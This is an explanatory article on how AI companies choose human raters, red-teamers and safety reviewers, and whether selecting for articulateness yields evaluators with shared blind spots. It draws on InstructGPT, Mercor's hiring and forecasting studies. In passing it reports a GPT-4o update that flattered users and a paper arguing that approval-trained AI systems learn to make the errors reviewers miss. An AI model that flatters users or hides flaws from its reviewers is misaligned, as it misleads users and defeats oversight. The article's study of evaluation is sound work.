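# Choosing AI evaluators for how well they argue, and the risk of shared blind spots

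## What is the worry about choosing evaluators who argue well?

The worry is that choosing AI evaluators for their credentials and how well they argue produces evaluators who make the same mistakes, so a company that adds more of them grows more confident without catching more errors. Evaluators are people who judge how AI systems behave, on behalf of the companies that build the systems or the bodies that test them. Raters score or compare a system's answers, red-teamers try to make it fail, and safety reviewers read the evidence about it and advise on its release. In some experiments, an evaluator judges a debate between two AIs. Companies and testing bodies choose these people partly by credentials, such as a degree, job title or publication record, and partly by articulateness. Articulateness is skill at expressing and defending a view, which is different from being right and shows in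 writing samples and interviews.

### How a judgment reaches the AI

Evaluators' ratings shape a chatbot through its training. The chatbot writes responses to a prompt, each response receives a score, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. People cannot score every response, so developers train a reward model, a second AI that predicts evaluators' preferences, to do the scoring. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes reward models as a way to distil human judgment and notes that developers use their scores as the training signal on open-ended questions. If an evaluator prefers a wrong answer, the reward model can learn that preference and apply it to thousands of answers that no evaluator sees.

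Developers fix weaknesses that red-teamers find. For its model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had internal and external testers hunt for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), fixed weaknesses they found, and reran attacks from earlier testing periods to check that the new model resisted them. OpenAI also used automated attackers. But if neither the testers nor the automated attackers try a particular attack, the testing won't lead to a fix for it.

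Evaluators' reviews inform decisions about whether to release a model. In the system card (a safety report published with a model) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists red-teaming and assessments by outside experts among the evidence for its judgments of catastrophic risk, along with automated tests and trials of how much a model helps people do dangerous work. For Opus 5 itself, however, the company ran only automated tests of chemical and biological risk, because the model did not go beyond an earlier one. For a later release, Anthropic said that testing by the research group METR was consistent with its own assessment of the risk.

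Anthropic engages workers through outside data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, so one platform's entry test could shape all three. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem* that human judgments enter at every stage of training and oversight, yet the cognitive and social properties of those judgments remain "strikingly under-examined".

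### Three reviewers and one wrong answer

Suppose a user tests positive for a disease and asks a chatbot how likely they are to be ill. The disease affects one person in a thousand, and the test gives a wrong result one time in a hundred. The chatbot replies in three clear paragraphs, cites a handbook and concludes that the chance is 99 per cent. The right answer is about 9 per cent, because among a thousand people, roughly one is ill and tests positive, while about ten healthy people also test positive.

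Three reviewers, all good writers hired through an essay and an interview, score the reply for accuracy. They give it 7, 8 and 9 out of 10, though it deserves a 1.

Part of the error is noise, which varies from one judgment to the next. The reviewer who gave 7 might have given 8 on another day. Averaging the scores of thirty such reviewers would remove nearly all the noise and leave an average close to 8, but the other seven points of error would remain. All three reviewers relied on the same cues, features of the reply such as its fluency and its cited source, and those cues misled them in the same direction. Errors that tend to go the same way on the same items are correlated errors. If most of the panel misses this kind of flaw whenever it appears, the panel has a shared blind spot.

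Suppose the three reviewers each check the same 100 flawed answers and miss 30 of them, and a single objection is enough to stop an answer. If their misses are independent, only about 3 of the 100 answers will get past all three (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.03). If they all miss the same 30, those 30 get through, and the second and third reviewers catch nothing that the first did not.

*Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine a larger panel, of twelve evaluators trained so alike that their biases correlate at 0.9, a figure assumed for illustration. Averaging their scores makes them steadier, cutting the noise to 0.29 of one evaluator's, but leaves them almost as biased as a single evaluator's. The panel reduces bias only about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators would, so 1.1 is its effective number of evaluators for this purpose.

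Agreement alone does not reveal shared blind spots, because evaluators also agree when they are all right. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured both kinds of agreement among AI judges. Nine language models looked at 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators counted as the correct answer. All nine models gave the same verdict on 319 pairs. They were right on 290 of these and wrong on the other 29, an error rate of 9.1 per cent. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02 per cent of their unanimous verdicts. Kohli estimated that the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges.

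People may be less alike than those machines. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators would amount to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the set of sentences. But the estimate treats annotators as interchangeable, so it cannot show what happens when an employer picks ones who resemble each other.

Looking for disagreement doesn't solve the problem either. Disagreement can expose one judge's odd mistake, but *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that disagreement alone cannot identify a mistake every judge endorses. The important property is validity, the correlation between an evaluator's judgments and the truth, and measuring it requires a source of truth outside the panel. For this reason, *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), which scored medical chatbots with AI judges from four companies, also had three doctors mark a sample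 of 50 replies without seeing the AI judges' verdicts. Doctors may share errors too. The cleanest way to measure validity is with known-answer items, which are test cases whose correct judgment someone has established in advance.

### Errors of fact and differences in values

Reviewers on a panel can share values as well as errors. For example, a chatbot might advise someone on whether an elderly parent should move into a care home. If three reviewers from similar backgrounds all like the answer because it puts the parent's independence ahead of safety, the panel may be unrepresentative, but no known-answer item will show that it is mistaken. The panel has made an error if all three overlook that the answer misstates the rules on public funding.

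Ratings usually mix judgements of fact with judgements of value. Irving and Askell (2019) observed in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that people's answers contain both when developers ask them whether an output is "better or worse". Researchers now tend to separate the two. AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda, which covers how to reduce systematic human error in training, assumes that each output has a quality that someone could in theory know, even if no one can tell at the time. Voudouris and colleagues list biased judgement and "plural and contested values" as separate obstacles to good supervision. The worry about shared blind spots is mainly about errors of fact. The complaint that evaluators come from too narrow a slice of society may be just as serious, but finding more accurate evaluators would not address it.

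### Four claims

The worry runs together several things that could be true or false separately:

1. Selection filters, meaning the tests and requirements that decide who becomes an evaluator, let articulate people through more readily than people who judge equally well and express themselves less well.
2. Articulateness is an imperfect sign of good judgment.
3. People who pass the same filter tend to err together, more than people who came in by different routes.
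4. The errors they share reach the AI or the release decision, because no other check catches them first.

A company might require a fluent essay but then choose evaluators entirely on a test of medical knowledge, so articulateness would hardly affect who gets in. Articulate people might judge better than others but still make the same mistakes as each other. Selecting for articulateness would then improve each evaluator but make adding more of them less useful. Or the panel might have a serious blind spot that an automated test happens to cover.

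Some direct evidence shows that human evaluators rely on the cues in the medical example. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators who scored chatbots' answers over three rounds tended to treat density and the number of references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible, and they missed factual errors. AISI's agenda mentions that people similarly judge whether to trust an expert by tone, confidence and crispness, even when they lack the expertise to check. An interviewer who hires people based on those signs would be making the same inference as an evaluator who approves answers based on them. This suggests how choosing evaluators who argue well might be linked to a shared blind spot, but the link is a conjecture. *Plausibility as Failure* did not compare articulate evaluators with others, and no study seems to have compared a panel chosen for articulateness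 with one chosen another way on the same items.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that shared errors could get through when AI systems that do safety research are trained on human approval. The training discourages mistakes that reviewers notice, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. If the reviewers also share biases, many approved studies can together support a safety assessment that is reassuring but wrong, and a company may deploy a dangerous system because of it. The argument is about future systems, and the paper does not measure how often this happens.

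### The search for "superjudges"

The idea of choosing evaluators for their judgment goes back to Irving and Askell, then at OpenAI, who were writing about debate. In this proposed training method, two AIs argue over the answer to a question and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The hope is that judges can follow arguments they could not have thought of, so that honest debaters win even on questions the judges could not answer on their own.

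Whether that happens depends on the judge. Debate will improve the verdicts of a person who gives up biases once a debater points them out. But a person who accepts whatever confirms a bias will reward the debater who feeds it, and the best-trained debater may then be the most misleading. Irving and Askell inferred, though they called it only an intuition, that debate might work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for those below it. They wrote that the region in between could be very wide, or that the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them.

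If there is such a threshold, it matters a great deal who judges. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project had found amateurs, called "superforecasters", who for years predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals. Practice improved their skill, and working in teams improved it further. Irving and Askell hoped that researchers could likewise "find, train, or assemble" superjudges.

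They suggested filtering candidates by comparing their verdicts with those of other judges, with those of people who had more time to think, or with known expert judgment. They wanted a filter that would work without an independent source of truth, since debate is meant for questions that lack one, but they accepted that researchers would need the truth to test the filter. They also doubted that credentials would work as a filter, because expertise in a subject may be quite different from skill at judging a debate, and expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts. They warned that good filters may not exist, and that any filter needs careful scrutiny because it could bias the choice of judges.

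The warning applies to their own first suggestion. If most of the candidates share a blind spot, a filter that compares each one with the rest will mark down the person who sees the flaw. The analogy with superforecasters is also limited for hiring, because superforecasters earned the name through a record of predictions that could be checked against events, and a writing sample or an interview gives no such record. Combining many judges may not solve the problem either, since Irving and Askell noted that majority voting can amplify weakly bad judgments as well as weakly good ones.

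Irving's 2026 paper with Bowkis suggests that he has since become less hopeful about selection. It lists carefully selecting and training judges among the ways to improve human judgment on hard research questions, but concludes that such measures will probably not be enough.

### The case for choosing them anyway

Evaluators who weren't selected for skill also make many mistakes. Ordinary users prefer fluent, agreeable and confident answers even when these lead them to rely on the system too much, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), so people who write well are not the only ones swayed by good prose. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), ten volunteers were given the deliberately hard task of reading records of AI sessions and judging which systems had followed their instructions. The volunteers agreed little more than they would have by chance, yet their majority vote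 failed to recognise any of the 15 compliant responses. In an informal debate on theoretical computer science that Irving and Askell describe, the lay judge misunderstood the question and picked the liar.

Knowledge seems to help evaluators. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, revisited an earlier study with encouraging results about human oversight of AI and found that the evaluators had probably done well in part because they knew things the models did not. This is a reason to select evaluators for knowledge, though that advantage shrinks as models improve. It is not yet a reason to select them for articulateness.

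A panel whose members make the same mistakes can still be better than one whose members err independently. If a flawed answer gets through only when all three reviewers miss it, three skilled reviewers who miss the same 10 of 100 flawed answers let 10 through. Three careless reviewers who each miss 50 independently let through 12 or 13 on average.

OpenAI's experience in April 2025 is the best real example in favour of choosing evaluators who argue well. An update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, probably partly because of a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a trial before launch, users seemed to like the new version, but some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users, launched the update, and began to withdraw it within days. The experts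 had noticed something that the users' ratings missed, though they never explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI overruled them partly because they had only a feeling to set against favourable numbers. A tester who could have identified the fault and argued their case might have stopped the launch, which is a reason to want articulate evaluators even if they judge no better than anyone else.

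## How are raters, red-teamers and safety reviewers chosen?

Companies choose evaluators using a few selection filters, often one after another. An applicant might need a degree to apply, then face an interview, then do a trial task. The company learns something different from each filter, and an applicant can pass any one of them while lacking something that matters for judging AI.

| Filter | What the company observes | What an applicant can pass without |
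|---|---|---|
| Degree or job title | That a university or employer once accepted them | Knowledge of the subject they will judge |
| Writing sample | How well they compose an answer | Skill at finding the flaw in someone else's answer |
| Interview with a person or an AI | How well they explain themselves aloud, at speed | The habit of checking before answering |
| Agreement with company staff | How often their verdicts match the staff's | The ability to see what the staff missed |
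| Known-answer test | How often they reach a verdict established in advance | Skill on questions with no established answer |
| Personal referral | That someone they know recommends them | Any demonstrated skill |
| Self-assessment | How confident they feel about a topic | Competence in it |

Writing samples and interviews reward articulateness, and degrees probably do too, since students earn them partly through essays. Only a known-answer test measures accuracy, and its results are only as reliable as its answer key. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on the quality of human labels and interviewed ten people who had worked on labelling projects. They point out that the "gold labels" researchers treat as the truth are often just labels from experts. If those experts are the company's own staff, a known-answer test can end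 up measuring agreement with staff instead of accuracy.

### OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT

OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of its screening in 2022, when it trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe hiring about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. The contractors wrote model answers and ranked the AI's answers, and their rankings trained the reward model. OpenAI wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful output, so it assessed candidates in four ways:

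1. **Flagging sensitive text.** The researchers labelled a set of prompts and answers for anything likely to provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual or political content. They then measured how often each candidate's labels agreed with theirs.
2. **Ranking answers.** Candidates ranked several AI answers to the same prompt by overall quality, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings.
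3. **Writing answers.** Candidates replied to a few sensitive prompts that called for nuance. The researchers scored each reply from 1 to 7 and averaged the scores.
4. **Self-assessment.** Candidates listed the topics or cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. OpenAI asked because it wanted a team that covered many groups and could not legally hire people by demographic.

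The researchers set soft cutoffs of 75 per cent agreement for flagging and ranking, and 6 out of 7 for writing, but made the final choice by their own judgement, working from anonymised results.

Only the writing test favoured articulate candidates, and because the researchers marked it, it also favoured those who shared their idea of a good reply. The flagging and ranking tests favoured candidates who thought like the researchers, and candidates could do well on them without writing anything. The self-assessment favoured confident candidates. OpenAI seems to have looked more for people who shared its standards than for people who argued well.

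Suppose the researchers ranked 100 pairs of answers and got 10 wrong. A candidate who judged all 100 correctly would agree with them on 90, while a candidate who made all the same mistakes would agree on 100. Both would pass a 75 per cent cutoff, so the cutoff would not exclude the better judge. But if more candidates passed than OpenAI had places for, and it took the highest scorers, it would prefer the one who shared the researchers' mistakes.

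Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the process aligned the model with the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)". The researchers continued to influence the contractors after hiring them by training them, writing detailed instructions for each task and answering questions in a shared chat room.

None of the four assessments included a question about education, yet 17 of the 19 contractors who answered an anonymous survey had a degree. Seven had a master's, and none had a doctorate. About three-quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi. The screening may have favoured graduates, or most of the candidates may already have been graduates. The survey doesn't show which, because it went only to people OpenAI had hired, and only about half of them replied.

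One result counts against the idea that screening raters for agreement with researchers makes them more like-minded. OpenAI hired a second group from the same suppliers without screening them, to find out whether people who had not trained the model would also like its answers. The unscreened raters agreed with each other 77.3 per cent of the time, compared with 72.6 per cent for the screened ones. But these figures do not measure how often either group agreed on a wrong verdict.

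The screened raters still had a lot in common. The researchers split them into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted the preferences of the left-out group 69.6 per cent of the time, only slightly below the 72.4 per cent they achieved for raters in the training groups.

### From crowdworkers to professionals

InstructGPT's raters judged answers on many topics. AI companies now also pay large numbers of professionals to judge work in their own fields. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of a feature from The Verge and New York Magazine, attributes the change to a weakness in the earlier ratings, which had trained chatbots to sound clever but left them too unreliable to be of much use. Programming was an exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. No such check exists for a financial analysis or advertising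 copy, so AI companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals who write detailed criteria for good work.

Brokers find raters, red-teamers and safety reviewers. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among the companies that supply programmers, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists to developers such as OpenAI and Meta. Pay can reach $150 an hour or more. Mercor began in 2023 as a recruitment platform that used AI interviews to match engineers abroad with technology companies. It changed its business after AI developers asked it to find professionals who could produce training data, and later used AI interviews to choose people who judge AI.

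About 30,000 professionals now work through Mercor each week, according to the company, and its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays its contractors more than $4 million a day. Many of them write questions and model answers, so not all are evaluators in the narrow sense. But those who write the criteria for a good answer influence the verdicts of everyone who later applies those criteria.

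Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, a typical advertisement, offers $50 to $60 an hour for writing research questions, answers and evaluation materials for a leading AI lab. Applicants must either be studying for a master's or have recently finished one, or have a bachelor's degree from a "prestigious institution" and two or three years' experience. They also need "excellent written communication skills" and the ability to summarise information clearly. They submit a CV, talk to an AI interviewer for three minutes and complete a short paid assessment.

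The job is open to people from any field, scientific or not, so Mercor is using the degree and the prestige of the university as signs of general ability, not specialist knowledge. The paid assessment might test accuracy, but the advertisement does not describe it. Requiring a MacBook also filters applicants, but only by what they own.

### Interviews with an AI

Mercor tells applicants to expect about 20 minutes of role-specific questions from an AI, which then produces a transcript and evaluates their performance. Some interviews cover technical experience, and others test language or reasoning. The company calls the AI interview "the standard and only method for screening talent", although its own advertisement also includes a paid assessment.

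Mercor advises applicants to "articulate clearly and succinctly" and avoid long pauses, which may prompt the AI interviewer to interject. Applicants who are interrupted can say they haven't finished. The guidance does not explain how the AI scores an answer or whether pauses count against anyone. Still, the advice suits people who can produce a tidy answer quickly, while an evaluator checking a difficult claim may do better to stop and think. Applicants can practise as often as they like and retake the real interview up to three times, so a good performance may partly reflect rehearsal.

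Mercor argues that interviewing applicants with AI makes evaluation consistent, fair and possible on a large scale. Consistency helps applicants, who don't have to worry about meeting an interviewer in a bad mood, but it could be a drawback when choosing a panel of evaluators. Fifty human interviewers have different tastes, which would partly cancel out across a workforce. If one AI system does all the interviewing and gives higher scores to a certain style of answer, it will do so for every applicant.

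A woman using the name Katya described how she was hired in the feature that 凤凰网 translated. She had worked as a freelance journalist and then in content marketing, until AI took over much of that work. Mercor's interviewer, a faceless male voice called Melvin, seemed to have read her CV and asked specific questions about it. A few weeks later, Mercor offered her work if she passed a background check and installed monitoring software. She joined several hundred people writing questions for a chatbot, ideal answers, and long lists of what made an answer ideal.

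The project ended within days. Mercor offered Katya a different job, scoring users' conversations with a chatbot for tone and how well it followed instructions. Many of the users seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. Mercor emailed her to sign a contract and join a Zoom induction 45 minutes later, and she doesn't mention taking a new test. She seems to have qualified for both jobs with a single interview, although writing a good answer and judging a conversation with a language learner are different skills. According to Mercor's guidance, an interview result carries over to any other application that requires the same interview.

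### Referral

Contractors can also refer people they know. Mercor offers $250 to $15,000 for each successful referral, paid as 20 per cent of the new contractor's earnings up to a cap (*Know great people?*). It advertises that referred candidates are "10× more likely to get hired". People can also upload their LinkedIn connections to see which match Mercor's jobs, and Mercor contacts those connections only if the referrer asks. Its competitor micro1 offers up to $3,000 for a placement, once the candidate has passed an interview with an AI called Zara (*Refer your network to help build the future of AI*).

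The tenfold figure comes from an advertisement for referrals, and it might only mean that people recommend suitable candidates. micro1, at least, still interviews referred candidates. But people's professional contacts tend to include former classmates and colleagues, so a workforce that grows by referral could fill up with people who learned the same things in the same places. Mercor's page doesn't include the share of its contractors who were referred.

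### Red-teamers

OpenAI's published approach to red-teaming focuses more on the make-up of the group than on testing each member. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that the company first decides which risks to examine and then looks for people to match. For GPT-4, it gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the possibility that the model would act autonomously or seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, experience with misleading images and biased depictions mattered more. The ideal group may vary by profession, education, age, gender, location and language. External testers can be individual specialists, academic groups or specialist firms.

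OpenAI has assembled large and varied groups in this way. It worked with more than 100 external red-teamers before launching GPT-4o, according to its entry for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a scheme in which AI companies report on their safety practices. Together, the red-teamers spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries. That is a much more deliberate effort at variety than anything in Mercor's advertisement for generalists.

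Blind spots can still arise before recruitment starts. OpenAI's own staff usually make the first decisions about what to test, because they know the model and have seen the early results. If they all overlook a risk, they have no reason to recruit a specialist in it. Ahmad and colleagues say that external testers help correct this by broadening the list of what to test, and that OpenAI often gives them open-ended instructions when looking for new risks. During tests of GPT-4o's speech, for instance, red-teamers found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice, which OpenAI had not intended.

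### Safety reviewers

Organisations as well as individuals review the evidence on a model's safety. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three arrangements. Outside organisations run their own evaluations of a model, other assessors review OpenAI's methods, and specialists try the model on tasks from their own work and answer a survey about it. OpenAI says good outside assessment needs specialised expertise, stable funding and rigorous methods, but it gives no criteria for choosing individuals. When OpenAI brings in METR or works with AISI, that organisation's hiring helps determine who examines the model.

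Assessors must sign non-disclosure agreements and let OpenAI review and approve what they publish, for confidentiality and factual accuracy. These terms protect sensitive information, but they exclude anyone who insists on publishing without the company's approval. OpenAI offers to pay all assessors regardless of their results, and some decline the money. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* also invites safety researchers to apply to test new models before release.

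For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI asked a panel of specialists to invent biological scenarios and try them on a version of the model that would answer any request. The panel scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. The task clearly required biological knowledge, but with no novices on the panel, the specialists had to imagine what a novice would find useful.

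Researchers have given more thought to which organisations should do this work. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) propose nine criteria for deciding whether a government, an AI company or an outside body should develop a given evaluation. One of their concerns is that AI companies have a conflict of interest when they assess their own models. Moving the work to an outside body may reduce that conflict, but its staff could have the same training as the company's and overlook the same things.

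Forum AI evaluates AI on politics and breaking news. Its *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* says that experts must understand the competing views on a topic and "frame the relevant arguments fairly and dispassionately". They must also have a public reputation, because Forum AI believes that experts with a reputation to protect are harder to pressure. This comes close to choosing evaluators for how well they argue, though the aim is fairness to all sides rather than skill at winning arguments.

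Forum AI also tries to avoid shared blind spots. To assess an answer about a disputed military strike, it would combine a former policymaker, an investigative journalist and an academic, because "each catches distortions the others might miss". The reasoning is plausible, but Forum AI offers no measurements to support it. All three would also be prominent people who built their careers on analysing public affairs, so they might all be slow to notice that an answer would confuse an ordinary reader. Their reputations could also make them less willing to disagree with respected colleagues.

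### Why companies use these filters

A 20-minute interview that an AI conducts, scores and reuses is much cheaper than giving every applicant a long known-answer test in the relevant field. For such a test, someone would have to write and check separate questions for oncologists, tax lawyers and advertising copywriters, and replace them whenever they leaked. Mercor already asks applicants not to share its interview questions. Known answers are also scarce for the work that matters most, since, as Harvey and colleagues remark, a company that knew the truth about every item would not need human labellers. Red-teaming is costly even without elaborate selection, and Ahmad and colleagues warn that organisations with less money may be unable to do it on a large scale.

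Companies also have to guard against fraud, since someone working from home for $50 an hour could pass off a chatbot's verdicts as their own. Mercor forbids contractors to use language models to write answers, rate responses or produce explanations. It interviews people on camera, sometimes with their whole screen shared, and requires proof of identity before it pays for a referral. A live interview is harder to fake than an emailed writing sample, so the growth of AI writing gives companies a reason to rely more on how people speak.

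Some tasks need specialists. Forum AI argues that a typical rater lacks the background to tell whether an answer about Iran's nuclear negotiations fairly presents the strongest arguments on each side. Ahmad and colleagues expect that evaluators will need more knowledge to judge the risk of an answer as models become more capable. A degree is a crude measure of such knowledge, but it is quick to check and takes deliberate study to earn.

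Finally, many evaluators have to write. OpenAI asks its red-teamers to document their findings, which can include a risk rating and the reasons for it. Its staff use these records to build automated tests, so a vague report of a serious flaw may go unused. Reviewers may also have to persuade the company. Outside assessors who examined how OpenAI had estimated the worst uses of its open-weight model gpt-oss submitted recommendations. OpenAI adopted some and gave reasons for rejecting others. A writing test for these jobs measures part of the work. That justifies requiring a certain standard of writing, but it is a weaker reason for preferring the best writer among applicants who all meet it.

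### What companies do not disclose

OpenAI was more open about InstructGPT than companies have typically been since. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) examined the public documents for six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. Most of the documents clearly described what raters had to do, such as choosing between two answers, but gave limited detail on how the companies selected and trained the raters or how the raters' backgrounds might affect the data. Recent documents gave especially little detail on how companies collected human feedback.

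The problem extends beyond the large AI companies. Harvey and colleagues found that labelling processes in general are poorly documented, and that teams often judge quality mainly by how much labellers agree, even though labellers can all misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way.

The most important missing figure is how often evaluators make the same mistakes. Ouyang and colleagues report how often raters agreed, but not how often they made the same error. Neither OpenAI's accounts of red-teaming and outside assessment nor Mercor's guidance for applicants gives this figure. Some companies may calculate it privately. Any company that gives several applicants the same known-answer test already has the data to do so, because it can count how often two people get the same question wrong.

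## Are people who argue well also better judges?

At least among forecasters, people who argue well are to some extent better judges. Those who predict world events accurately tend to explain their predictions differently from those who predict badly, and a computer can use the explanations to tell the two groups apart better than chance. Human readers usually learn less from the same explanations, partly because they give longer ones more credit. Reasoning ability does little to stop people favouring their own side, and debaters tend to become convinced of whatever position they have to defend.

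Most of this evidence comes from forecasters, political experts and competitive debaters. Applying it to AI evaluators is an inference.

### What accurate forecasters have in common

Forecasting tournaments are a good place to study judgment, because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 events over two years. The participants were more intelligent and better informed about politics than the general population, so the study compared capable people with each other.

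According to researchers quoted in OODA Loop's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions?*, accurate forecasters were good at inductive reasoning and spotting patterns, were open-minded, and tended to look for information that went against their favoured views. Training in probability and working in teams that discussed their reasons also helped. People who updated their predictions more often and spent longer thinking about them did better too.

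The list doesn't include skill at expression, but some of the traits on it could show in an argument. Someone who looks for contrary evidence, for example, may mention it when explaining a view. An essay or interview could therefore reveal good judgment even if eloquence itself does nothing to improve judgment.

### What a written argument reveals

Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, tested whether writing reveals forecasting skill on Good Judgment Open, a website where users estimate the chance of an event and can explain their estimate in writing. They ranked 2,284 users by accuracy, adjusting for the difficulty of the questions, and trained language models to tell the best from the worst by their writing alone. The models were right about 70 per cent of the time when they compared the top and bottom few hundred users, and about 65 per cent when the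 two groups included nearly everyone. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

Another of their tests resembles using a writing sample in hiring. The models read only each person's earliest justification and ranked the writers. Of the 100 people they ranked highest, between 64 and 67 were in the more accurate half. The number was 62 when people were ranked by the accuracy of that first forecast, which cannot be calculated until the outcome is known.

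But by two standard readability formulas, the 500 most accurate forecasters wrote text that was harder to read than that of the 500 least accurate. Choosing people by the readability of their writing would therefore have tended to favour the worse forecasters. The most accurate forecasters also used more numbers, referred more to past events, quoted outside sources more often, expressed more uncertainty and used less emotional language.

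In *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) looked for styles of reasoning in forecasters' explanations of their predictions. One style associated with accuracy was the use of comparison classes. For example, before predicting whether a ceasefire will hold, a forecaster might ask how often similar ceasefires have held.

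*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a later, larger study, used language models to look for many more patterns. It covered 55,463 forecasts with written explanations from the Good Judgment Project's four seasons in a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. GPT-4o scored each explanation from 0 to 2 on 60 patterns, such as statistical reasoning, oversimplification and extreme confidence. The researchers combined the scores into a single measure of quality and compared it with accuracy.

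The researchers measured accuracy by squaring the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 per cent for an event that happened would score (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. They then compared each score with the score of the median of the previous 11 forecasts on the same question, so that nobody gained by choosing easy questions.

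The quality of an explanation had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of the forecast it accompanied. When the researchers averaged each forecaster's work over a season of at least ten questions, the correlation was 0.51. If both quantities follow bell curves, the forecaster with the better explanations will be the more accurate of two about 67 per cent of the time. For two single forecasts, the one with the better explanation will be more accurate about 56 per cent of the time. Luck is one reason for the difference. A sensible forecast of 10 per cent looks bad whenever the unlikely event happens, but such accidents matter less over many forecasts.

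The measure identified weak forecasters better than it identified the best ones. When Karvetski and colleagues sorted forecasters into nine equal groups by the quality of their explanations, average accuracy rose by 0.24 across the bottom three groups, 0.12 across the middle three and 0.08 across the top three. This supports using a writing sample to reject the weakest applicants more than it supports choosing the best writer among the rest.

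Forecasters' past accuracy predicted their later accuracy better than their writing did. Accuracy in one season had an average correlation of 0.70 with accuracy in the next, on a measure that also rewarded answering more questions. The correlation was 0.55 for the quality of their explanations and 0.30 for the length. An employer can get something like a track record by giving applicants enough questions with known answers.

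### What impresses readers

Employers usually judge writing samples by a reader's impression. Karvetski and colleagues could also test such impressions, because some forecasters in the tournament's last season had rated other people's explanations for usefulness on a scale from 1 to 5. The raters had a checklist of good forecasting practice and had already forecast the same questions themselves. They did not see the probability that each explanation was meant to support.

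For the 5,190 explanations with at least three ratings, the average rating had a correlation of only 0.07 with accuracy, compared with 0.23 for the GPT-4o measure. A reader who picked the higher-rated of two explanations would have found the better forecast about 52 per cent of the time. The raters also agreed little with each other, with an average correlation of 0.33 between pairs.

In explanations, they liked several features that correlated with accuracy and disliked several that correlated with error, but they gave some features far too much weight and others too little.

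| Feature of the explanation | Human ratings | Accuracy of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and concrete reasoning | Higher | Higher |
| Oversimplification, gut feeling or vague generalities | Lower | Lower |
| Length | Much higher (correlation of 0.62) | Almost unrelated (correlation of −0.03) |
| Extreme confidence | Almost no effect, allowing for other features | Lower |

Length was the cue that most clearly impressed raters without helping them identify accurate forecasts. They hardly reacted to extreme confidence, even though it was the strongest predictor of an inaccurate forecast when the researchers considered all the features together.

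Forecasters who write longer explanations tend to be slightly more accurate. Zong and colleagues found that the best 500 forecasters wrote about 69 words per justification and the worst 500 about 47. Karvetski and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 between forecasters' accuracy and the typical length of their explanations. Better forecasters may write more because they put in more effort. But the length of a single explanation was almost useless for judging the forecast it accompanied.

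Human ratings were more useful when the researchers averaged them over a person's work. Among 141 forecasters with at least ten rated explanations each, the correlation with accuracy was 0.40, not far below the 0.50 for the computer's measure. It fell to 0.26 when the researchers included forecasters with as few as one rated explanation. A correlation of 0.26 is enough to pick the better of two forecasters about 58 per cent of the time. An employer who reads one essay from each applicant probably can't pick the better of two applicants any more reliably.

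Raters did better in a separate experiment, which asked them how helpful each explanation was for updating their own forecasts. Across 42,809 explanations, their ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.19, slightly above the computer's 0.16. The computer was still better at identifying good forecasters, by 0.46 to 0.33. Perhaps a checklist leads raters to reward writers who cover every item, while asking whether an explanation helped makes them think about the answer. But the two studies also used different questions and forecasters, so the way raters were asked to judge explanations may not be the reason.

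### Confidence and credentials

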